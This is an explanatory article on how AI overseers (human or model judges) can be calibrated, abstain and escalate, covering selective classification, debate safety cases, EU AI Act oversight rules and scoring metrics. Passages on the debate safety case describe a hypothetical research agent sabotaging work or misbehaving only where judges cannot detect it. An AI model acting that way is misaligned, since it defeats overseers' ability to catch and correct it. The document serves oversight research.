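# Calibration and abstention of overseers as criteria for trustworthy AI oversight

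## What it means for an overseer to know when it cannot judge

AI oversight is the work of judging what an AI system produces or does, so that people can correct the system, train it further or stop it. The overseer can be a person, a second AI model, or some combination of the two. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers now give much of the work to language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use "AI oversight" only for models scoring and supervising other models. The wider sense also includes human overseers, who, like models, cannot judge some cases and may not notice which ones.

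An overseer's answer on a single case is a *verdict*, such as "correct", "unsafe" or "the first answer is better". In training, a developer can turn verdicts into rewards, which make the model more likely to produce whatever the overseer approved, including mistakes the overseer missed. Before a release, an overseer may judge thousands of test answers, and the number of unsafe ones it counts helps decide whether the model is released at all. Verdicts can also approve or block single actions of a model already in use. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, sends each of its tool calls through a classifier meant to block irreversible or destructive actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier replaces a human who would otherwise click "approve" each time. People who do that for long stop paying close attention, according to Anthropic's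 *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, so the human verdicts were not always reliable either.

A judge's verdicts can be badly wrong, and a bare list of them doesn't show which ones to distrust. In one of the comparisons by Goel and colleagues, a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded free-text answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from another developer. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against the key, the small model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The two formats are not strictly comparable, but the judge ranked the weaker model higher.

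### The vocabulary

A bare list of verdicts omits the overseer's *confidence* in each one, a number from 0 to 1 that should equal the probability that the verdict is right. Someone who is "90% sure" that the shop closes at six has given a verdict with a confidence of 0.9.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she announces an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days for which she announces 30%, and so on for every figure she uses. A match between averages is not enough, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred several language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often each model chose to hand a decision to a human. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but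 on individual tasks they ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on a set of loan applications, to 27 points too high, on spotting toxic comments.

*Discrimination* is the degree to which right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days in her town, and announces "30%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated over the year, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

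*Abstention* means declining to give a verdict. Machines that read handwriting have done this for decades. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a system at the US standards institute NIST that read hand-printed forms. A badly written 3 can look like an 8, even to a human reader. The system recorded such characters as "unknown" and left them for a typist. An overseer usually abstains when its confidence is below a set level, called the *threshold*. A verdict at or above the threshold is an *accepted verdict* and is used without further review.

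*Coverage* is the share of all cases that receive an accepted verdict, and *selective error* is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The remaining cases go to a stronger judge or a human expert, which is called *escalation*. The US Postal Service (USPS) does this on a large scale. Its coverage is the share of addresses its machines can read, which has risen from fewer than half in the 1990s to about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). When every computer method has failed, an image of the address goes to human operators who type it in, as USPS explains elsewhere. The one remaining centre for this work, in Salt Lake City, still receives about 2.3 million images a day. Selective error would be the share of machine-read letters sent to the wrong place, which the 99% figure does not measure.

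### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Suppose Overseer A and Overseer B judge the same 1,000 outputs, and each gets 800 right. A reports 80% confidence on every output. B reports 95% confidence on 600 outputs and gets 570 of them right. It reports 57.5% confidence on the other 400 and gets 230 of them right.

Both are perfectly calibrated. A's verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. B's verdicts are right 95% of the time at 95% confidence (570 of 600) and 57.5% of the time at 57.5% confidence (230 of 400). Accuracy and calibration alone do not distinguish A from B.

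At a threshold of 90%, B abstains on 400 cases and keeps 600, of which 30 are wrong, giving a selective error of 5% at 60% coverage. A abstains on everything. At a threshold of 80%, A accepts everything and makes 200 errors. No threshold can separate A's cases because each has the same confidence. If A skipped 400 cases at random, about 120 of the remaining 600 verdicts would be wrong, so its error rate would still be 20%.

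If an expert who is always right decides the 400 escalated cases, 30 errors remain in the whole thousand with B and about 120 with A. The expert spends the same amount of time either way.

So a useful ability to abstain needs discrimination, which calibration alone does not supply. Abstention can still work when calibration is poor. Suppose that B inflates its numbers and reports 99% and 90% where it used to report 95% and 57.5%. The order of the cases has not changed, and a threshold of 95% still yields 5% error at 60% coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) relies on this fact and requires only that confidence rank the cases coherently. But a user who takes the inflated numbers at face value and sets the threshold at 90%, expecting no more than one error in ten, would accept all 1,000 of B's verdicts, of which one in five is wrong. Discrimination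 limits what abstention can achieve, and calibration lets a user choose a threshold by reading the numbers. Where calibration is poor, the user can instead choose a threshold by counting the errors above each candidate in a sample of cases with *reference labels* (answers that the tester treats as correct).

B's confidence also matches its accuracy only on average. It is wrong on 30 cases where its confidence is 95%, and abstaining discards 230 correct verdicts. Garris and Wilson met the same problem with their forms. A system that rejects ambiguous characters will also reject some that it had read correctly, and every rejection adds to the typing that the system was meant to reduce.

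### From the reject option to the risk-coverage curve

The idea comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, included a *reject option*, the freedom to leave a character unread, in the theory of such machines. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between the rates of error and rejection. Under this rule, the machine rejects a character when its most likely reading is not probable enough, and the cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Chow also showed that one can calculate the optimum system's error rate from its pattern of rejections alone. This is plausible because, if Overseer B is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a user knows that 5% of those verdicts are wrong without checking any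 of them.

Chow's solutions assume that the designer knows the true probabilities, but the designer of a real machine has only its internal signals. The NIST group compared two ways of using those signals: a plain threshold on the strongest output of the character-reading network, and a second neural network trained on all the first network's outputs to accept or reject each reading. Garris and Wilson expected the second network to do better, but it did not. They attributed this to the first network's other outputs holding almost no further information about whether the reading was right, so an effective checker would need information that had not already passed through the classifier. The result comes from one system reading digits, but it gives a reason to doubt that a second judge can find an overseer's errors from the overseer's scores alone.

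El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption of known probabilities and asked what a machine can promise when it has learned from a limited set of labelled examples. They named the *risk-coverage trade-off* and defined its two sides. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts case x and 0 if it rejects it. Then

coverage = average of g(x) over all cases

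risk = average of [loss(x) × g(x)] ÷ coverage

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, risk is the same thing as selective error. A system can always reach zero risk by rejecting everything, so a low error rate means nothing until one knows the coverage that goes with it. El-Yaniv and Wiener looked for a better route to zero: keep every candidate rule that fits all the labelled examples, and answer only where those rules agree unanimously. With a finite stock of candidate rules, coverage approaches 100% as examples accumulate. With an infinite stock there is no general guarantee, and they constructed a case in which any learner that insists on zero error has to reject everything.

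Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks. They preferred setting a target error rate to specifying Chow's costs, arguing that costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the corresponding goal as maximizing coverage while keeping the selective error within the target.

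A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective error on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 100%, to show all the available combinations. Each point corresponds to one threshold, and lowering the threshold moves the point to the right. At 100% coverage the overseer judges everything, so the curve ends at its ordinary error rate, which is 20% for both A and B. As coverage decreases, A's curve stays flat at 20%, while B's falls steadily to 5% at 60% coverage and then stays there. If an overseer made the same 200 errors but ranked them all below its 800 right verdicts, its curve would drop to zero at 80% coverage, which is the best possible result with that many errors. The table gives a few points, assuming that the overseer chooses at random among cases with equal confidence.

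| Coverage | Selective error, Overseer A | Selective error, Overseer B | Selective error, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.4% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Real curves are smoother. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to answer every case. Using the network's strongest output as its confidence, they measured an error of 4.9% at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%. The error fell fastest over the first few points of coverage given up. They also compared two confidence measures for the same kind of network on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs. One was again the strongest output, and the other was how much the answer varied when they switched off parts of the network at random. At 60% coverage,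 the strongest output gave an error of 10% and the other measure gave more than 20%. This is the contrast between A and B in a real system, and it came from the choice of confidence measure.

### Where oversight is harder than reading digits

All of this work dealt with cases that have a correct answer. Whoever filled in the form meant a 3 or an 8, and El-Yaniv and Wiener explicitly assume that every case has one correct label. Much of what an AI system writes has no such label. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies thresholds, coverage and escalation to language models that judge which of two texts is better, with a cheaper judge passing the cases it is unsure about to a stronger one. The reference label is the preference of the majority of human annotators. On a set of chatbot answers where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it judged every case,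 the method exceeded 80% while judging 79.1% of the cases. This improves agreement with annotators, but they can be wrong. If most of them prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it, an overseer that scores perfectly on this test will endorse the mistake with high confidence.

Labels are also scarce. Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold for their ten-class network, and Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs in their tests on summaries. When only an expert can tell whether a long proof or a large program is right, each label may take hours.

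When an overseer abstains, someone else must be able to judge the case. A postal operator can usually read an envelope that the machine cannot. Garris and Wilson wrote that, given the technology of the time, a machine could at best match human readers, so people could both supply the correct answers and read the characters the machine rejected. An overseer of advanced AI may have to judge a system more capable than itself, and perhaps more capable than any available expert. It may then fail to recognise that it cannot judge a case. The NIST reader had a simple version of this problem. When an earlier step fused a 5 and a 6 into a single image, the network, which could choose only among the ten digits, returned a 7.

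Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judge models, a judge gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. They also found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They did not examine how confident the judges were in their verdicts, but we can infer that a judge has no particular reason to hesitate when it shares the false belief behind a wrong answer. Its error will then probably be among its confident verdicts, which a confidence threshold does not remove.

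## Deciding whether a use of oversight needs an overseer that can abstain

Confident errors do more damage in some uses than in others, so a developer has to decide for each use whether to require an overseer that can abstain. The argument for requiring one is that overseers are systematically wrong on some questions, and asking them again does not help. If an overseer flags such a question, someone can withhold the verdict or pass the case to a better judge. Otherwise, the mistake becomes a reward or an approval. Testing accuracy alone is therefore not enough, because it does not measure how many errors the overseer flags.

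### Systematic errors and what becomes of them

Two judges can each be right 90% of the time but have different effects on a model trained on their judgments. If a judge errs at random on one case in ten, the model still gets more reward on average for answering truthfully on every topic. If the judge is instead always right on nine topics out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, the model gets more reward for answering falsely on the tenth topic, and further training only strengthens the habit. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on this difference. They expect random errors to average out over the course of training and worry only about systematic ones.

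Real overseers have both kinds of fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors, and *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that evaluators may misunderstand what an AI system did in a complex task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect similar trouble in research on whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended. A researcher there may have to judge how much an honesty test reveals about a system too dangerous to try out, or how much independent evidence ten studies with the same assumptions provide. None of this shows what share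 of an overseer's questions is of this kind, and for checking arithmetic it may be close to zero.

Training can raise the share of mistakes that reviewers miss. Rewarding approved outputs removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to look. Some may also be errors that no human would make. They give the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

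The claim that flagged errors do little harm is mostly right. Bowkis and colleagues contrast a research programme whose researchers know they have found no way to make the next model safe with one that produces a convincing safety assessment containing errors nobody has noticed. The developer can hold the model back in the first case but releases it with confidence in the second. In training, however, when an overseer withholds a verdict, the model gets no feedback on that question. Its behaviour on the flagged questions then depends on what it learned from easier ones, and nobody can check that behaviour directly.

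Unflagged errors do not always last, either. Physicists abandoned the aether because they kept testing and revising their ideas, and a faulty program that slips past a reviewer often crashes soon afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments of very capable AI lack this protection, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This part of the argument therefore depends on how soon people discover a wrong verdict and how much harm it does before then.

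A harder problem is that an overseer has little reason to doubt a verdict that rests on its own false belief. Physicists asked in 1880 how confident they were in the aether would hardly have expressed doubt. If an overseer's sense of doubt is unreliable in this way, the warning that a verdict may be wrong has to come from something else, such as the form of the argument or the type of question.

### What a debate protocol does when it cannot settle a question

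Buhl and colleagues draw a warning from the form of the argument. Their paper sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent by *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and are rewarded according to the verdict of a judge, who is either a human or a model imitating one. In the version the paper considers, one system (the prover) breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other (the estimator) gives each claim a probability.

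A debate follows only one line of argument, but its result is supposed to match that of a process far too large to run, in which the systems would explore every argument and counterargument and a judge would decide every branch. Training can bring the debaters only close to that result, so the method needs *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the final answer. Stability can easily fail. Suppose that a conclusion needs 50 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 61%. If each probability is one percentage point lower, a difference too small for any judge to notice, the conclusion's probability drops to about 36%.

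The protocol returns no answer to such questions. Buhl and colleagues infer that instability does not make the protocol output falsehoods, so it may be safe for every question but useful only for the stable ones. They concede that it would not be very useful if a large fraction of the relevant questions were unstable, and they list the size of that fraction among the things nobody has yet measured. Returning no answer is also safe only because the person asking is a developer with a research question, who loses time without a reply, whereas a doctor in an emergency would still have to act.

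This form of abstention does not depend on the judge feeling unsure, but it does not address systematic human error. A stable argument can still rest on a claim that every judge gets wrong. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the judges' systematic errors stay within bounds, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among its most challenging parts. They suggest checking judges against known answers in fields like mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields without such answers. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by Geoffrey Irving, one of Buhl's co-authors, proposes a protocol for cases where the share of human errors is bounded.

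### Can people know where their theories stop working?

Irving defended the general idea in 2025, in an online discussion of the safety case with Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and the philosophy of decision-making. Dai worried that debate would push judges towards questions unlike any they had considered before. He said people handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and can leave them with wrong views that are hard to change. Irving broadly shared the concern. He was looking for protocols that assume people are right most of the time on familiar questions and that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those questions.

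They disagreed about whether anyone could tell how far is too far. Irving used physics as an analogy. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales, but people know the speeds and scales at which they have tested it. Suppose AI systems discover the theory that replaces it, and no method of oversight lets people verify the new theory. Oversight may still be able to do something easier, which is to establish that a given question lies outside the range where people have good reason to trust the old theory. People would use the old theory inside that range and decline to answer outside it. This would limit capability, because the AI systems would know things that nobody could safely use. Irving added that the plan works only if people can safely accept that limit. If success in a contest between AI systems required the better theory, those without it would lose.

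Dai replied that philosophy has no such map. He pointed to formal theories of rational choice and of ideal learning from evidence, which looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. He argued that people can see that these theories fail on some questions but cannot formally describe the domain in which they hold. He expected disaster if an AI system relied on Newtonian physics for all its physics questions, especially if an adversary could exploit the gaps. Irving had conceded that if people need AI advice on questions too far from familiar ground, a protocol that declines those questions will not be competitive, and Dai said that this was exactly his concern.

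Irving thought philosophy was like physics before relativity, with known cases where the older theories fail and several candidate replacements. Dai found the state of decision theory far more confusing than that. Neither persuaded the other, and Irving said he was not at all confident in his view.

The analogy works best where one can measure how far a case is from those already tested. A method for training AI models may have a track record on models up to a certain size and tasks up to a certain length, and an overseer can decline to vouch for it beyond those limits. Moral and philosophical questions have no obvious equivalent of speed or size. A list of known counterexamples shows some of the cases where a theory fails, but not where the failures begin. Much oversight, though, concerns code, experiments and factual claims, and Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to conceptual and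 empirical questions that involve no value judgements. Dai's objection applies most strongly to the questions they leave out.

### Protocols that rely on calibrated participants

Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, states a more modest aim than knowing the limits of a theory. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he said that a judge should be "calibrated enough to be able to avoid costly mistakes" on questions that people could not otherwise judge. How much calibration a judge needs then depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, so it can be imprecise about its uncertainty on trivial questions if it abstains when it should on dangerous ones.

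A newer protocol relies on the advisers being calibrated and requires almost nothing of the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models, the consultants, discuss a question on which they disagree. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the source of their disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model, the judge, reads the discussion and gives the final answer. On 620 hard exam questions that exactly one consultant had got right at the start, the judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after debates in which both models had to defend their first answers. Following the better consultant in each pair would have given 64.6%.

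Jiang and colleagues' central theorem is that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with this protocol as with debate, provided both consultants are reasonably calibrated. They measure calibration by the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a consultant always has at least 50% confidence in the answer it picks, the squared gap for each wrong pick is at least 0.25, so the share of wrong picks is at most four times the average.

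But calibration alone does not ensure a low score. A consultant who is 60% confident every time, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. The bound then guarantees only an error rate of at most 96%. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only when consultants are usually right as well as calibrated.

The consultants reported high, medium or low confidence, which Jiang and colleagues counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. The consultants' scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.14 when they chose the right answer and from 0.41 to 0.55 when they chose the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were well calibrated on moves towards the truth and badly calibrated on misleading ones. But a consultant that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The measured scores therefore suggest that the models were nearly as confident when wrong as when right,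 like Overseer A, whose confidence never varied.

The judge did not make up for this. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge for which Jiang and colleagues report the figure, adopted the consultants' shared answer in at least 99.5% of the cases where they had one, and the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. When both settled on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the error carried over into the verdict. Calibrated consultants might have kept disagreeing and left the question open. A judge that could tell when it was unable to check a consensus would have been a second safeguard, but the protocol as tested had neither.

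### When a low average error is enough

Some uses of oversight can do without abstention. In the *low-stakes* settings that Buhl and colleagues describe, developers can let some errors through and correct the system as they go. A setting is low-stakes if the most harm that a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before the developers retrain it, is small compared with everything at stake. A judge that scores chatbot answers for politeness is probably in this position, because one bad score changes very little.

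The errors also need to be independent, or at least not to cluster in the same runs. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are wrong, and serious sabotage takes 50 wrong actions in one run. The average run then has ten wrong actions, and if the errors are independent, a run with 50 will practically never happen. But the average is also ten if one run in ten has 100 wrong actions and the rest have none, and each of those runs has more than enough for serious sabotage.

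Buhl and colleagues take precautions against this. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, because a hostile system might misbehave only where the judges cannot detect it. Their agent works in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run to make it harder for the agent to coordinate over time. They also accept a research paper from the agent only if several debates in a row find in the paper's favour. This greatly reduces random error. If each of five debates has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly passing a false paper, all five will pass only about one in 3,000 false papers. But if the judges share a blind spot, the later debates add nothing to the first. Buhl and colleagues also say that their argument breaks down altogether where a few errors could cause great harm.

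A developer can also keep an overseer away from questions it cannot judge, so that it does not have to recognise them itself. In the safety case, developers send the agent only questions from a field where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and they monitor conversations with its advisory copy to make sure that the questions stay in scope. The developers then have to know what the overseer cannot judge, but they have more time than the overseer and can use test results. This approach works only when hard cases look different from easy ones, so it fails when a routine-looking change to a program contains a flaw that the reviewer does not understand.

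Finally, the value of an abstention depends on what happens to the case afterwards. If the only available expert believes the same falsehood as the overseer, escalating the case won't correct the error. If doing nothing is as dangerous as doing the wrong thing, withholding a verdict protects nobody. The lower error rate on the accepted verdicts is then a poor measure of the outcome for everyone affected, because someone still has to decide the other cases, perhaps by guessing.

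### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act also gives much of the job of oversight to people other than the overseer. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the Act's preamble, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the provider of such a system should identify suitable oversight measures before selling it. Where appropriate, these should include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

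The main rule is Article 14. In the text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable these people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
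- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation;
- stop the system in such a way that it comes to rest in a safe state.

The article deals with the limits of the AI system and hardly mentions those of the overseer. It does not require overseers to state their confidence or show that they can identify cases they cannot judge. The right to disregard an output helps only a person who already doubts it. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on machines, and that the duty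 to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring abstention in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so if either one is in doubt, the default is no action. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

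As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also allows the Commission to limit duties such as those in Article 14 for some regulated products, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

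### A short decision procedure

A developer can decide whether a particular use needs an overseer that can abstain by working through three matters in order.

1. **Cost of one error.** Estimate the worst harm that a single wrong verdict could do, and check whether wrong verdicts are likely to come in groups. If serious harm would take many errors and they are close to independent, a low average error is enough.
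2. **Reversibility.** If one error, or a group of them, could do serious harm, ask whether someone would notice and undo it in time. If so, later checks can do the work of abstention.
3. **Availability of a fallback.** If the harm would be permanent, look for a better judge or a safe default. If there is one, require an overseer that can abstain, and test that ability. If there is none, abstention will not help, and the developer should narrow the task or keep the decision away from that overseer.

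An AI judge that compares pairs of short news summaries to produce training data doesn't need to be able to abstain, as long as the developer knows its average error rate and checks samples regularly. One wrong comparison among 100,000 does almost no harm. A systematic preference, such as one for summaries that sound certain, causes many errors and could do more harm, but the developer can have people reread a random sample, find the preference and retrain the model before release. Abstention might still save money by showing which pairs people should review.

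Another use of oversight is the assessment that decides whether a company releases a model more capable than any before it. One wrong approval could cause great harm, and the company may be unable to reverse it if others have copied the model or the model has already acted. A better judge may not exist, but keeping the model unreleased while gathering more evidence is a safe default, at least for a while. This use needs an overseer that can answer "the evidence is inconclusive" and a company that treats that answer as a reason not to release.

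## Testing whether an overseer's confidence matches its accuracy

Before relying on an overseer to say when the evidence is inconclusive, a developer has to check that it is confident and doubtful on the right cases. The tester chooses cases like those the overseer will judge in use, obtains a reference label for each, collects the overseer's verdicts and stated confidence, scores them against the labels, and reports how far the scores could be off by chance. Cases that nobody can judge have no reference label and are left out of this test, so a second test deliberately includes such cases.

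### Cases, labels and verdicts

The best way to choose test cases is to draw them at random from the outputs the overseer will see, since textbook examples are usually too easy. If unsafe outputs are rare, the tester may have to add more to get a large enough sample. Calibration depends on the mix of cases, so the tester must then give the added cases less weight in the scores.

Reference labels have to come from a better source than the overseer, such as experts with more time, the results of running a program, or a computer-checked proof. People who supply labels shouldn't see the overseer's verdicts first, which could sway them.

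The overseer should give a verdict and a confidence on every case, including those where it would normally abstain. Otherwise the tester cannot know whether an abstention prevented an error or discarded a correct verdict, or how a different abstention threshold would have changed the results.

### Scoring calibration

The tester first sorts the verdicts into *bins*, groups with similar confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use bins of equal width, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin m, the tester calculates

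accuracy(m) = right verdicts in the bin ÷ all verdicts in the bin

confidence(m) = average confidence in the bin

A *reliability diagram* groups an overseer's verdicts into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the overseer is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for two image classifiers, an old one with five layers and a newer one with 110. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high, while the old one's points were close to the diagonal. A reliability diagram doesn't show how many verdicts are in each bin, so a large gap may be due to chance in a bin with only three.

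*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = sum over bins of share(m) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

where share(m) is the fraction of all verdicts in bin m. The ECE is 0 for both Overseer A, which reports 80% every time, and Overseer B, which reports either 95% or 57.5%, although only B can usefully abstain. A developer who tries only to keep ECE low could even do damage. Replacing all of B's confidences with 80% would leave its ECE at 0 and turn it into A.

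The *Brier score* also depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the measure that Jiang and colleagues used for their consultants:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The two overseers score:

A: 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.160

B: 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4 × 0.2444 ≈ 0.126

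In B's line, 0.0475 is the average squared gap for verdicts at 95% confidence, and 0.2444 is the average for those at 57.5%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) explains that a forecaster cannot improve its expected Brier score by reporting anything other than its best estimate, which matters if a developer trains an overseer on its score.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

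Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

calibration term = sum of share(m) × (confidence(m) − accuracy(m))²

resolution = sum of share(m) × (accuracy(m) − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if wrong) into two parts. If every verdict in a bin has confidence p, and a fraction q of them are right, the average squared gap in that bin is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when confidence matches accuracy, but the second part remains. Resolution measures how much the bins differ in accuracy. For a given overall accuracy, higher resolution means a smaller average of the second part over all bins.

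Overseers A and B both have a calibration term of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.160. They differ only in resolution, which is 0.034 for B and 0 for A, leaving A with just the uncertainty term.

The same Brier score can result from different combinations of calibration, resolution and uncertainty. If B inflates its confidence to 99% and 90%, its calibration term rises to 0.043 and its score to 0.169, worse than A's. Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, and B would then fail that test. B could still abstain as well as before, because its ranking of cases by confidence would not change. Brier scores from test sets of different difficulty are not comparable, because the uncertainty term changes with the overseer's accuracy.

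### Scoring discrimination

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the ranking. Pick one right verdict and one wrong verdict at random. Then

AUROC = chance that the right one has higher confidence + ½ × chance of a tie

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A scores 0.5 because every pair of one right and one wrong verdict is a tie. B gives high confidence to 570 of its 800 right verdicts and low confidence to 170 of its 200 wrong ones, so the right verdict has higher confidence in 61% of pairs and ties in 35%, for an AUROC of about 0.78. Inflating an overseer's confidence levels doesn't change its AUROC if their order stays the same. AUROC also doesn't measure how often an overseer is wrong, so one that is wrong half the time but always less confident when wrong still scores 1.

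The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) combines the ranking with the error rate. In the form given by *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns the identification of molecules, it is the selective error averaged over every coverage from 0 to 100%:

AURC = ∫ selective error(c) dc, for coverage c from 0 to 1

| Measure | Overseer A | Overseer B | B with inflated numbers |
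|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.169 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AURC | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

A perfect ranking with the same 200 errors would have an AURC of about 0.021.

A less obvious fault of AURC is that it depends heavily on the few most confident verdicts. At very low coverage only those verdicts remain, so one error among them makes the selective error very large. Among 1,000 verdicts, an error in the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the 500th. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives a case where AURC improves although both AUROC and accuracy get worse. It proposes a variant (AUGRC) that divides the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of accepted cases, which reduces the factor of 11 to about 2. A tester may well want confident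 errors to count for more, but AURC is a poor way to achieve that because one or two cases can change it so much.

Both areas also average over thresholds that nobody would use. If the developer knows what error rate it can tolerate, coverage at that rate is easier to interpret.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose that 95% of a model's outputs are acceptable. An overseer that always answers "acceptable" without reading the outputs is right 95% of the time but catches none of the unacceptable ones. If it reports 95% confidence each time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.0475, far better than B's on the harder cases.

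*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects accuracy for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is ordinary accuracy. Chance agreement is how often the overseer's verdicts would match the reference labels if it assigned its usual mix of verdicts at random. For the overseer that always answers "acceptable", both are 95%, so kappa is 0.

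An overseer that does read the outputs also has an accuracy of 95% if, among 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 unacceptable ones along with 40 acceptable ones. It calls 8% of the outputs unacceptable, so chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878, and kappa is 0.072 ÷ 0.122, or about 0.59.

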